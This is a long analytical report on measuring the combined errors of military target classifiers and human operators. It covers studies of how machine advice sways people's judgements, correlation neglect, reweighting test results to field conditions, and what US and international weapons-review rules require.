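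This work gives no figure that a tester could substitute for the invented error rates. The participants were not military operators looking for targets, and they chose between categories as different as a chair and a bear, whereas an operator may have to distinguish a shovel from a rifle. In many of the experiments, they saw each picture for a fifth of a second. With more time, they would probably have misread fewer pictures, but the remaining errors might have overlapped more.

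Error consistency also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a network labels a dog a chair and a person labels it a cat, the two count as agreeing because both are wrong. In targeting, a classifier might nominate a farm lorry as a military vehicle while the operator mistakes it for a fire engine. Both are wrong, but the operator would still reject the nomination. A tester therefore has to count the cases where both choose a military category.

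Outside vision, people and machines can share many errors even when they have different strengths. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared how a language model and members of the public separately answered questions about facts, long texts and deception. The model was wrong on 31.1% of the questions, and on 8.9% it was wrong while people were right. If both percentages refer to the same questions and to people's majority answers, people were also wrong on about 71% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 50% of all questions. Each still did better on some kinds of question, such as simple searches for people and searches in several steps for the model.

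A limited search of two research databases found no public study that scored a target classifier and human operators on the same military images and reported how often both were wrong. Two near misses show what such a study would have to add:

- *Overhead MNIST* (2021) compares people with a small classifier on thumbnails cut from satellite images, but in terms of average accuracy.
- Lin, Chang and Liu (2014), in *Developing and Evaluating a Target-Background Similarity Metric for Camouflage Detection*, tested how well measures of image similarity matched people's ability to find camouflaged targets. Those measures estimate how hard a target is to see and do not classify it.

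Armed forces may hold better data. If the individual answers from the US Air Force's 1997 radar experiment survive, they would show how often people working alone failed on the same images as the software. They would cover only the task of finding a missile launcher, not that of judging nominations.

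## Measuring how the classifier's answer changes the operator's judgement

In service, operators see a box around an object before they judge it, and the box may change what they think they see. Comparing their answers with judgements operators make of the same objects without the classifier shows how large this influence is.

### Adding influence to the calculation

Take the objects of class x that the classifier wrongly nominates. Let r(x) be the share that operators accept, and p_H(x) the share that operators judging alone would take for military targets. The influence is

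r(x) − p_H(x).

Suppose that in the 10,000-object example the box raises acceptance from 2% to 4% for plain objects and from 50% to 70% for ambiguous ones.

| | Plain objects | Ambiguous objects | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| Errors on them by operators judging alone | 1.8 (2%) | 100 (50%) | 101.8 (35%) |
| Wrong nominations that operators accept | 3.6 (4%) | 140 (70%) | 143.6 (50%) |
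| Difference due to influence | 1.8 | 40 | 41.8 |

Uncaught misidentifications rise from about 102 to 144. Of these, 20 would occur even if the classifier and the operators erred independently, shared difficulty adds 82, and influence adds 42. As a share of all civilian objects, the total is

mh + cov(p_M, p_H) + Σ q(x) p_M(x) [r(x) − p_H(x)],

where m and h are again the average error rates of the classifier and of operators judging alone. Hiding the classifier's answer from the operators could prevent at most the 42.

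Almost all of the 42 errors involve ambiguous objects. The box doubled the acceptance rate for plain objects, but that rate was so low that the increase added fewer than two errors over 90 nominations.

Both rates must come from the same objects. Subtracting the operators' overall error rate of 6.8% from the 50% acceptance rate would give an influence of 43 percentage points instead of 14, because most of that gap comes from objects that are hard for both the classifier and the operators.

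An operator can be a poor safeguard even when the classifier has little influence on their judgement. If operators judging alone took every figure behind a wall for a fighter, the classifier's box could not raise their error rate. Its influence would be zero, but the operators would still catch none of the classifier's mistakes about such figures.

The difference between the two rates is also a net figure. The 40 extra acceptances of ambiguous objects might come from 40 operators whom the box misled into accepting, or from 55 whom it misled and 15 whom it made suspicious enough to reject an object they would otherwise have accepted. People also change their minds for no apparent reason. In the British mammography trial described earlier, each reader judged the same case with and without the software, and the two decisions differed about 28% of the time. Some of those changes may have been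 random, so one operator's change of mind is poor evidence of influence, and a tester needs the rates over many judgements.

### Random advice in the laboratory

The cleanest way to isolate the influence of advice on people's judgement is to give them advice that carries no information. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues did this with 135 people in a simulated drone operation (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024).

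In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight pictures of places, each shown for about two thirds of a second with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could change the answer, and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said it could be wrong and had stressed that the decision was the participant's, but the participants did not know that its answers were random.

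Participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed and kept their answer 98.8% of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but their answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time, little better than chance.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the robot's influence. If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed, participants gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. When the robot was wrong, their error rate therefore rose from 28% to about 66%, an influence of 38 percentage points.

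Participants gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, and they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Those who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

That difference in confidence may explain why the robot influenced participants so much. They had to remember a symbol that had already vanished, so they couldn't check the robot's claim against it. Holbrook and colleagues say that they didn't intend the task to model real target identification. An operator usually still has the image on the screen, but if it doesn't show what a person is carrying, looking again may not help the operator check the classifier's answer.

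Advice had much less influence on people who could check it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

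The main analysis covers the algorithm's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by comparing the picture with a guide. After statistical adjustment for differences such as age and experience with AI, cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of the rounds with wrong advice, and the public in 18.2%. In the robot experiment, the comparable figure was about 38%.

Wrong advice can't mislead people who are already wrong, which explains part of the gap between the robot experiment and the public's result. In the practice rounds, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If their accuracy stayed about the same in the experiment, members of the public gave up roughly 35% of their correct answers when the algorithm contradicted them, and cadets about 11%. On this estimate, the public's rate is not so far from the 53% in the robot experiment,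 and the cadets stand out even more.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' resistance, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets may instead have needed the advice less because they were better at recognising aircraft, although accuracy in the practice rounds did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

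The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is doubtful, so it is not good evidence that distrust is the bigger problem. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, which is about the total number of easier rounds with the algorithm's advice that the design would produce. The totals therefore appear to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, a participant who was right at first and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

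The cadets' result is encouraging for operator confirmation of unambiguous objects. The question remains open for ambiguous ones, because the analysis excluded the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden.

### Advice that is wrong on the hard cases

Random advice is as likely to be wrong on an easy item as on a hard one. A real classifier makes most of its mistakes on items that people also find hard, so operators most often need to correct it when their own judgement is least reliable.

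Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how a model's real errors affect people's judgements, using text rather than images. The 416 participants made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether a factual claim was true, a model was lying, or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from a language model, each with a short reason. A third group used software that split the task into parts and filled in most of them.

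Help from a model made groups of three people less accurate on items that the model got wrong when it answered by itself, and more accurate on items it got right, so their overall accuracy changed little. Deciding by vote, the groups were right on 62.5% of all items without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the divided task, which used a different model. On items the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the list and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided task. On items it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with the list and 11.5 with the divided task.

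The results for the list can be split into the same three parts as the targeting example. The model was wrong on 34.7% of the items and unaided people on 37.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 13% of the items. The other two parts can be calculated from people's accuracy, with and without help, on the items the model got wrong.

| | Expected if errors were independent | Added by shared difficulty | Added by influence | Total joint errors |
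|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting example, 10,000 objects | 20 | 82 | 42 | 144 |
| Shi and colleagues, list of answers, 3,957 items | 515 | 354 | 221 | 1,090 |

Independent errors make up nearly half of the second total because each judge was wrong on more than a third of the items. In both rows, shared difficulty adds more errors than influence does.

The figure of 221 is at the upper end of what the evidence supports, because the comparison between people with and without help was observational. The groups may have differed in other ways, and Shi and colleagues say the comparison doesn't identify a causal effect. The answers people saw also came from separate runs, so they weren't always the ones the researchers had scored as the model's errors. On two of the eight sets of items, the scored model could search the web but the assisting model could not, so some of the lost accuracy may be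 due to a poorer assistant.

It is difficult to tell whether people err because the software influenced them or because the item is hard for both. The software listed its candidate answers in random order and hid which one it preferred. When its preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right answer in a lie-detection test, and 16% in a test of judging conversations. They could not have been deferring to the model's ranking, because they didn't know it. Either the written reason for the wrong answer persuaded them, or whatever led the model to that answer also led them to it.

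The results on unsafe plans are the most comparable to decisions about approving an attack. Unaided groups recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while groups with help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method. However, the groups with help were more accurate than unaided groups on safe plans.

#### Missing marks on mammograms

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) tested experienced professionals on mammograms. The 60 cases were chosen to include an unusually high number of software failures. The software had marked ten of the 30 cancers correctly, put marks in the wrong place on eleven, and put no marks on nine. Twenty readers examined the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others examined them without.

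| Software's output | Cancers recalled by readers who saw the marks | Cancers recalled by readers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 21% | 46% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer correctly marked | 81% | 90% |

Readers without the software also missed 54% of the unmarked cancers, so the difficulty of the images accounts for that much of the 79% failure rate among readers who used it. The remaining 25 points are the apparent influence of the missing marks. Testing only the readers with the software might have led someone to blame it for the full 79%.

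Experienced readers who re-examined the X-rays, knowing where each cancer was, judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on them. Without those six, readers who saw the software's output recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers who didn't see it recalled 54%, so the gap hardly changes.

The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The bottom row of the table shows that the readers who saw correct marks also recalled fewer of the marked cancers than the other group did, although correct marks should not make readers miss cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the first group was more reluctant to recall patients in general. If so, the missing marks account for less than 25 points.

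All the readers in the first group had used the software in the earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, but this time it missed two thirds. Only ten of them returned a questionnaire about the change, and four of those thought the software had missed the same proportion as before. Operators could be slow to notice a similar decline if a classifier were used in a new region or season.

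Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have seen something suspicious and taken the missing mark as reassurance. An unmarked cancer corresponds to a military target without a box, so these explanations apply most directly to missed targets. The second applies equally to wrong nominations, where the box tips an uncertain operator towards "military" instead of "normal".

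#### The best readers

The same group later reanalysed the original trial and also took the readers' skill into account. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues sorted the 60 cancers by how many readers missed them without help, and the readers by how well they had distinguished cancers from normal cases.

With the software, the share of difficult cancers that the six best readers recalled fell by 14.5 percentage points, from about 40% to 26%. The share of easy cancers that the other 44 readers recalled rose by 1.6 percentage points.

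This seems to imply that influence harms the best operators most, because they have the most correct judgements to lose. The evidence for this is weak, since the loss amounts to about 13 of some 90 readings. The researchers also decided which readers counted as good and which cancers as difficult after seeing where the software seemed to help and hurt. People whose first results are unusually good also tend to do less well the second time by chance alone, though the researchers thought this was unlikely to have affected the result much.

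The cause of the loss is also uncertain. If wrong marks had misled the best readers, the effect should have appeared when the cancers were split into those with correct marks and those without, but neither group showed a statistically significant effect.

The same data contain firmer evidence that the cancers readers found difficult were also difficult for the software. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. Povyakalo and colleagues call this a weakness in a decision aid, because the aid helps readers least on the cases where they need help.

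### A lower threshold or a poorer eye

Operators may accept more wrong nominations because they have become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or because they now say "target" on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. In the theory, each object gives the observer evidence of some strength, and the observer says "target" when that strength exceeds a threshold. The measure d′ (d-prime) is the difference between the average strength for targets and for non-targets, divided by the spread within each group. Lowering the threshold makes people accept more targets and more non-targets but leaves d′ unchanged.

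In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues applied this theory to 12 expert image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. The analysts marked targets in radar images that contained 10 to 18 objects. In some blocks of images, boxes surrounded the objects that a simulated recognition system had chosen, and the researchers told the analysts what share of the boxes was correct. For comparison, the analysts examined mirror images without boxes.

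| Share of boxes that were correct | Change in the share of targets marked | Change in the share of other objects marked |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +13.4 points | +9.6 points |
| 50% | −0.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 33% | −13.5 points | −4.9 points |

The analysts marked more objects, both targets and non-targets, with a good system and fewer with a poor one. Setter and colleagues concluded that the boxes shifted the analysts' threshold but left their ability unchanged. The evidence for unchanged ability is weaker than the evidence for the shift. The published differences in d′ are as large as 0.25, and their signs don't match the figures they are based on. A test of 12 people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

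The changes for non-targets also understate the effect on how often operators accept wrong nominations, because they include objects that had no box. If, for example, a quarter of the non-targets had boxes and accounted for the whole 9.6-point increase, acceptance of wrong nominations would have risen by about 38 points.

Soldiers show a similar pattern with human targets. In a virtual environment, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) gave soldiers a detector that highlighted figures without identifying them, but was more likely to highlight either hostile or friendly ones. The soldiers treated a highlight as a hint about whether a figure was hostile. Their threshold for identifying highlighted figures moved with the detector's bias, though by less than would have been ideal. A box labelled only "object detected" may thus influence identification if operators learn what sort of object the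 software usually finds.

A lower threshold can be rational. In the targeting example with 2,000 real targets, 1,800 of the classifier's 2,090 nominations (86%) are correct. Suppose the box raises acceptance of correct nominations from 80% to 90%. Operators then approve 180 more real targets, along with the 42 extra misidentifications. This is worthwhile unless one misidentification counts for more than about four missed targets.

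Operators can also kill civilians by rejecting a correct classification. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that answer under extreme stress. In a test, the condition where the classifier answers correctly measures the risk of this error.

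Other research on experts is no more consistent. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, note that even studies in which the software offers one recommendation for an expert to accept or reject reach different conclusions about whether experts rely on it too much. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because influence depends on how good people believe the software to be, as it did for the radar analysts, and on whether they can check its answer, as the cadets could. Finding little influence on trained people who have clear pictures therefore doesn't show that the software would have little influence on the same people looking at a blurred figure with something over its shoulder.

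### Counting the same evidence twice

Even an operator who does not overrate the classifier can commit correlation neglect, the error of treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent, when combining its answer with his or her own impression. This is like counting two people who read the same newspaper report of a crime as if they were two witnesses who saw it from different windows.

Suppose there are 2,000 targets among 12,000 objects, so the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 5. The operator sees a long, thin shape on a person's shoulder, and targets are four times as likely as civilians to show this shape. The odds become 4 to 5, a probability of 44%, and the operator leans towards rejecting the nomination. But the operator counts the classifier's nomination as further evidence of the same strength, so the odds become 16 to 5, or 76%, and the operator accepts. If the classifier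 responded only to the same shape, its answer adds no evidence and the probability is still 44%.

A commander who sees only that the classifier and the operator agree can make the same error. In the example, operators who are not influenced by the classifier's answer accept 1,440 correct nominations and 102 wrong ones, so about one agreed target in 15 is a civilian object. Someone who assumed independent errors would expect only 20 wrong acceptances, or one in 74. If the classifier's answer does influence operators, and the number of correct acceptances stays the same, the share rises to one in 11, because part of the agreement then comes from operators adopting the classifier's answer.

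*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the benefit of an AI's advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for combining the advice badly with what the person already knows. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the value of the new information. A person who combined the advice perfectly with their own knowledge could never lose on average, because they could always ignore the advice. The model assumes that people neglect the correlation between the advice and what they already know. This assumption rests on laboratory experiments by the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, in which people combined information from several sources.

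Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a later paper by the same group, give exact conditions for harm when there are two possible answers. Each judge has a number of clues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Capability, written τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI, measures how informative each one's clues are in total. Trust, β, is the weight that the person gives to the AI's evidence, with 1 as full weight. A person who ignores the overlap completely becomes less accurate with the AI's help than alone if

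λ > 1 − β/2 and τ_A < τ_H (β + 2λ − 2)/β.

If the person fully trusts the AI, its help can be harmful once it shares more than half of its clues with them. If it shares 90%, its help is harmful unless the AI is at least 80% as capable as the person. When overlap is high, improving a weak AI can at first make the person less accurate, because they count more shared evidence twice.

However, the model predicts only a small loss of accuracy, at most about 1.4 percentage points, for a person who fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap. Counting a clue twice usually makes people surer of an answer they would have given anyway. Double counting reverses the answer only when it makes the clue outweigh something that points the other way, such as the knowledge that most people in a village are civilians. The formula above excludes this case because it assumes that both answers are equally likely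 beforehand.

Correlation neglect is therefore a poor explanation for a loss as large as the 18 points in the robot experiment. The robot's answers were random, so they contained no evidence to count twice. The participants trusted those answers too much. In targeting, the more serious effect of counting evidence twice may be on the operator's confidence. An operator who would have been 60% sure may become 90% sure and no longer feel the doubt that should stop an attack.

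Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from an earlier experiment in which 315 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a language model's response. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the data ruled out the assumption that they ignored the overlap completely. GPT-4o, one of the two language models, was right 88.4% of the time by itself, while the people it helped were right 85.1% of the time and would have done better to trust it more.

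These results are evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines, but the conditions were favourable because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the other model. In the theoretical model, distrust also protects people. At the level of trust that the researchers measured, even a person who ignored the overlap completely would be harmed only if it exceeded about 86%. An overlap that high is far above anything in their data, but it is plausible when a classifier and an operator look at the same frame of video.

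## Estimating the error rate in the field and what a legal reviewer may conclude

Error rates from a test on images mostly of buses are a poor guide to the error rate in a farming district at harvest time, when covered lorries are common. To estimate the rate there, a tester can use reweighting, which keeps the measured error rate for each class of object but replaces the test's mix of classes with the mix expected in the field.

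### Replacing the test's case mix

Let q_F(x) be the share of civilian objects in the field that belong to class x. The expected rate of uncaught misidentifications is

Σ q_F(x) p_M(x) r(x),

where p_M(x) is again the classifier's rate of wrong nominations and r(x) is the share of them that operators accept when they see the classifier's answer.

In the running example, the classifier wrongly nominates 1% of plain objects and operators accept 4% of those nominations, so 0.04% of plain objects become uncaught misidentifications. For ambiguous objects the two rates are 20% and 70%, which gives 14%. Only the weights change from row to row in this table:

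| Ambiguous share of civilian objects | Uncaught, plain | Uncaught, ambiguous | Total per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| 10% | 4 | 140 | 144 |
| 30% | 3 | 420 | 423 |
| 50% | 2 | 700 | 702 |

An ambiguous object is 350 times as likely as a plain one to be misidentified without being caught, so the total number of uncaught errors depends almost entirely on how many ambiguous objects there are. Raising their share from 10% to 30% nearly triples that total.

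To estimate the field mix, a tester can draw objects at random from recent footage and ask people who know the area to sort them into the test's classes. The classifier's nominations are a poor substitute for a random sample because they contain far too many ambiguous objects. The footage should come from the places and hours in which the system will operate, because a drone following suspected fighters films a different mix from one watching a motorway.

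Reweighting by class works only if the objects within each class are as hard in the field as they were in the test. In the earlier example, the 1,000 ambiguous objects were split into a harder and an easier half, which produced 145 joint errors when operators judged alone. If 800 of them were in the harder group instead of 500, the total would rise to 226. The share of ambiguous objects would still be 10%, so a tester who reweighted only by "plain" and "ambiguous" would miss the increase.

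### Stating the uncertainty

Suppose a tester stages 480 ambiguous civilian scenes. The classifier wrongly nominates 96, and operators, one per nomination, accept 67 of them. The simplest margin of error comes from treating the 67 as a share of all 480 scenes, which gives 14%, with 95% limits of about 11% and 17%. The tester also stages 600 plain scenes. The classifier wrongly nominates six and operators reject all six. With no uncaught errors in 600 scenes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% for plain objects.

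The tester then applies these limits to every case mix that seems plausible. The results below are per 10,000 civilian objects, with the limits rounded to the nearest ten.

| Ambiguous share | Lower limit | At the example's rates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 74 | 130 |
| 10% | 110 | 144 | 220 |
| 30% | 330 | 423 | 550 |

The upper limits are somewhat conservative, because both classes are unlikely to be at their worst plausible rate at once. Within a row, the upper limit is roughly two or three times the lower one, while the highest figure in the table is about eleven times the lowest. More test scenes would narrow the range in each row but leave the differences between rows, so a tester with money left over may learn more from a better survey of the area than from a bigger test.

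Some objects in the field will belong to no class in the test, such as a beekeeper in a veil or a lorry carrying irrigation pipes. If the survey finds that 2% of civilian objects are of this kind, they could add anywhere from 0 to 200 uncaught misidentifications per 10,000, because the test doesn't measure their error rate. At the rate for ambiguous objects they would add 28, which is a reasonable minimum allowance because objects that the testers overlooked may also be missing from the classifier's training images. The estimate should label this allowance as an assumption and include the worst case beside it.

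### When the old results no longer apply

Reweighting adjusts for how often each class occurs, but not for a change in the error rates within a class, which an opponent can cause deliberately. Suppose an armed group starts to travel in ordinary buses. Developers retrain the classifier to look for them, and it now wrongly nominates 10% of civilian buses instead of 1%. Operators who have heard the same news accept half of those wrong nominations instead of 4%. The rate of uncaught misidentifications for civilian buses rises from 0.04% to 5%, a factor of 125.

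An attack on a decoy, such as an inflatable launcher, wastes a missile and harms civilians only if they are nearby. But decoys also lower the share of nominations that are correct, and the Israeli image analysts described earlier marked fewer objects of every kind when they knew that many of the boxes were wrong. After either tactic appears, the tester needs new matched pairs that include the vehicles or decoys in question, and new answers from the classifier and from operators working with and without its help.

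A software update can reduce the classifier's errors and still make the system more dangerous. For example, an update might eliminate all 90 wrong nominations of plain objects but raise the error rate on ambiguous ones from 20% to 25%. Total wrong nominations would fall from 290 to 250, but uncaught misidentifications would rise from 144 to 175.

After an update, the tester can repeat part of the test without new operator trials by running the new version on the stored images and comparing its errors with the answers that operators gave alone, which don't depend on the software. This works only if the developers haven't used those images for training. Operators must still judge the new version's wrong nominations so that the tester can measure how often they accept them. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a Pentagon software instruction that connects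 operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that deliver updates. ("DOW" is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) A pipeline can rerun the comparison on stored images overnight, but it can't automate the operators' judgments.

Operators also change over time, but no software update marks when. If months of seeing mostly correct nominations led operators to accept 90% of the wrong ones on ambiguous objects, up from 70%, uncaught misidentifications would rise from 144 to 184. Service logs would show more acceptances, but an improved classifier could produce the same increase. The tester therefore has to retest experienced operators on new staged scenes, including some without the classifier's answer, because their unaided skill may have declined.

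It is unclear how much of this monitoring happens. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty.

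A change in the operator's task requires a completely new test. US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes a future move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The difference between initiating an attack and monitoring it matters most when time is short. Suppose operators can examine only three quarters of the nominations. If an attack needs their approval, the unexamined quarter are not attacked, and 108 misidentifications get through. If the attack proceeds unless they stop it, the unexamined quarter are attacked too, and 180 misidentifications get through.

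### What the current rules require

None of the three main sets of rules appears to require a record of the errors that a classifier and an operator make together.

US Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the most detailed of these. It requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It also requires monitoring to identify when changes in the design or the operating environment call for more tests. These provisions cover most of the changes described above, but neither the directive's policy requirements nor the duties it gives the Pentagon's testing offices include counting joint errors.

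The strictest review procedure leaves out most systems with operator confirmation. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development, again before fielding, and again if the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, need no such approval. They are exempt because of the operator, so the procedure assumes that the operator's check is effective, which a test of joint errors would measure.

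The directive may soon change, if it hasn't already. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the 2023 version was still in force in May. No updated text seems to be public. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing military and intelligence AI, and a requirement to keep joint error data would fit naturally among them.

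Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It does not prescribe a method of review or particular evidence, or require states to publish their findings. The United States is not a party but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on how the directive's review process applied to any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers ask for joint error data when no rule requires it.

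What reviewers should examine is also disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If reviewers examine only the missile, they may never see the classifier's test results.

A September 2026 US memo on weapons against drones calls for faster legal reviews, within ten days of receiving the required information, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. Ten days is enough to read a table of joint errors but not to produce one, so the table must be on the list of required information from the start. The memo also tells approving officials to use test results that another part of the department has already accepted for the same threat. If they did this with target classifiers without reweighting the results,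 the error rates would reflect the first user's mix of cases instead of their own.

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, took place in Geneva in November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

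Accounts of the decision mention no requirement for test data. The talks also concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so even a strong treaty might not cover a classifier if an operator must approve every target it nominates.

### What test results can support

A reviewer with class-by-class results can tell where the operator's check works. In the example, operators reject 96% of wrong nominations of plain objects but only 30% of wrong nominations of ambiguous ones. That difference could justify approving the system for some objects and conditions, and requiring further evidence, such as data from a second sensor, before an attack on a covered lorry or a person carrying something long.

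An average error rate doesn't support this kind of conclusion. The 144 uncaught misidentifications are 1.4% of civilian objects. If 100 of the 10,000 objects are farm workers with long-handled tools, the classifier could nominate 60 of them and operators could accept 54 without changing the totals. A system with an average error rate of 1.4% could therefore misidentify more than half of these workers.

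A reviewer also can't tell from the rate per civilian object how many of the approved attacks would be aimed at civilian objects. In the earlier example with 2,000 real targets, one approved target in 11 is civilian. If there are only 200 real targets and nothing else changes, operators accept 144 correct nominations and 144 wrong ones, so half of the approved targets are civilian. A reviewer who approves a system based on tests for a major war should not assume the same figures will hold in a village with a handful of fighters.

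Nor does an operator's acceptance by itself remove legal doubt about an ambiguous object. Take 200 nominations of which half are correct, and assume that operators accept 80% of the correct ones whatever the object looks like:

| | Correct nominations accepted | Wrong nominations accepted | Accepted nominations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the civilian objects are plain | 80 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 95% |
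| If the civilian objects are ambiguous | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 53% |

For ambiguous objects, the operator's acceptance raises the probability that the nomination is correct from 50% to only 53%. If there was enough doubt to trigger the presumption of civilian status before the operator looked, almost as much remains afterwards. Only further evidence about that particular object could resolve that doubt.

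Test results are still relevant to whether a commander acted lawfully in a particular attack. Gary Corn, a former senior legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system. A commander who knows that operators accept 70% of wrong nominations of covered lorries has less reason to rely on an operator's acceptance than one who was told only that a human had checked the nomination. But a good test result can't make an attack lawful if other evidence at the time indicated that the target was a civilian.

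### Whether the law requires a number

Additional Protocol I requires feasible verification but sets no maximum error rate, and official policies do not give a figure either. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares policy phrases that include "appropriate" human judgement in the United States, "appropriate human oversight" in Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO.

The practical argument for a threshold is that without one, a reviewer has no clear point at which to reject a system, and developers don't know what they must achieve. The US directive takes a policy step in this direction by making a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

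However, what is feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile can do less to verify a target than analysts who have watched a house for a week, so a single limit would be too strict for the crew or too lenient for the analysts. The system in the example would also meet a 1% limit on the average error rate where one civilian object in 100 is ambiguous, but exceed it where one in ten is. Separate limits for each class would prevent that, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to farm workers is acceptable.

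A reviewer could compare the weapon with human practice instead of applying a fixed limit. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, proposed comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit people or objects by mistake. If the autonomous weapon erred less often, using it might count as one of the feasible precautions in Article 57. CNA attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. A reviewer who ignored such human mistakes could keep a safer system out of use.

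On this measure, the system in the example does well. Operators judging alone mistake 6.8% of civilian objects for targets, while the classifier and operators together misidentify 1.4%. However, comparing these rates can mislead if the software also increases the number of objects that people examine. If unaided operators have time for 1,000 civilian objects a day, they misidentify 68. If the classifier lets them examine 10,000, the daily number of misidentifications rises to 144, despite the lower rate. The increase in pace is realistic. General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command, said his command had built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, Lyngaas reports.

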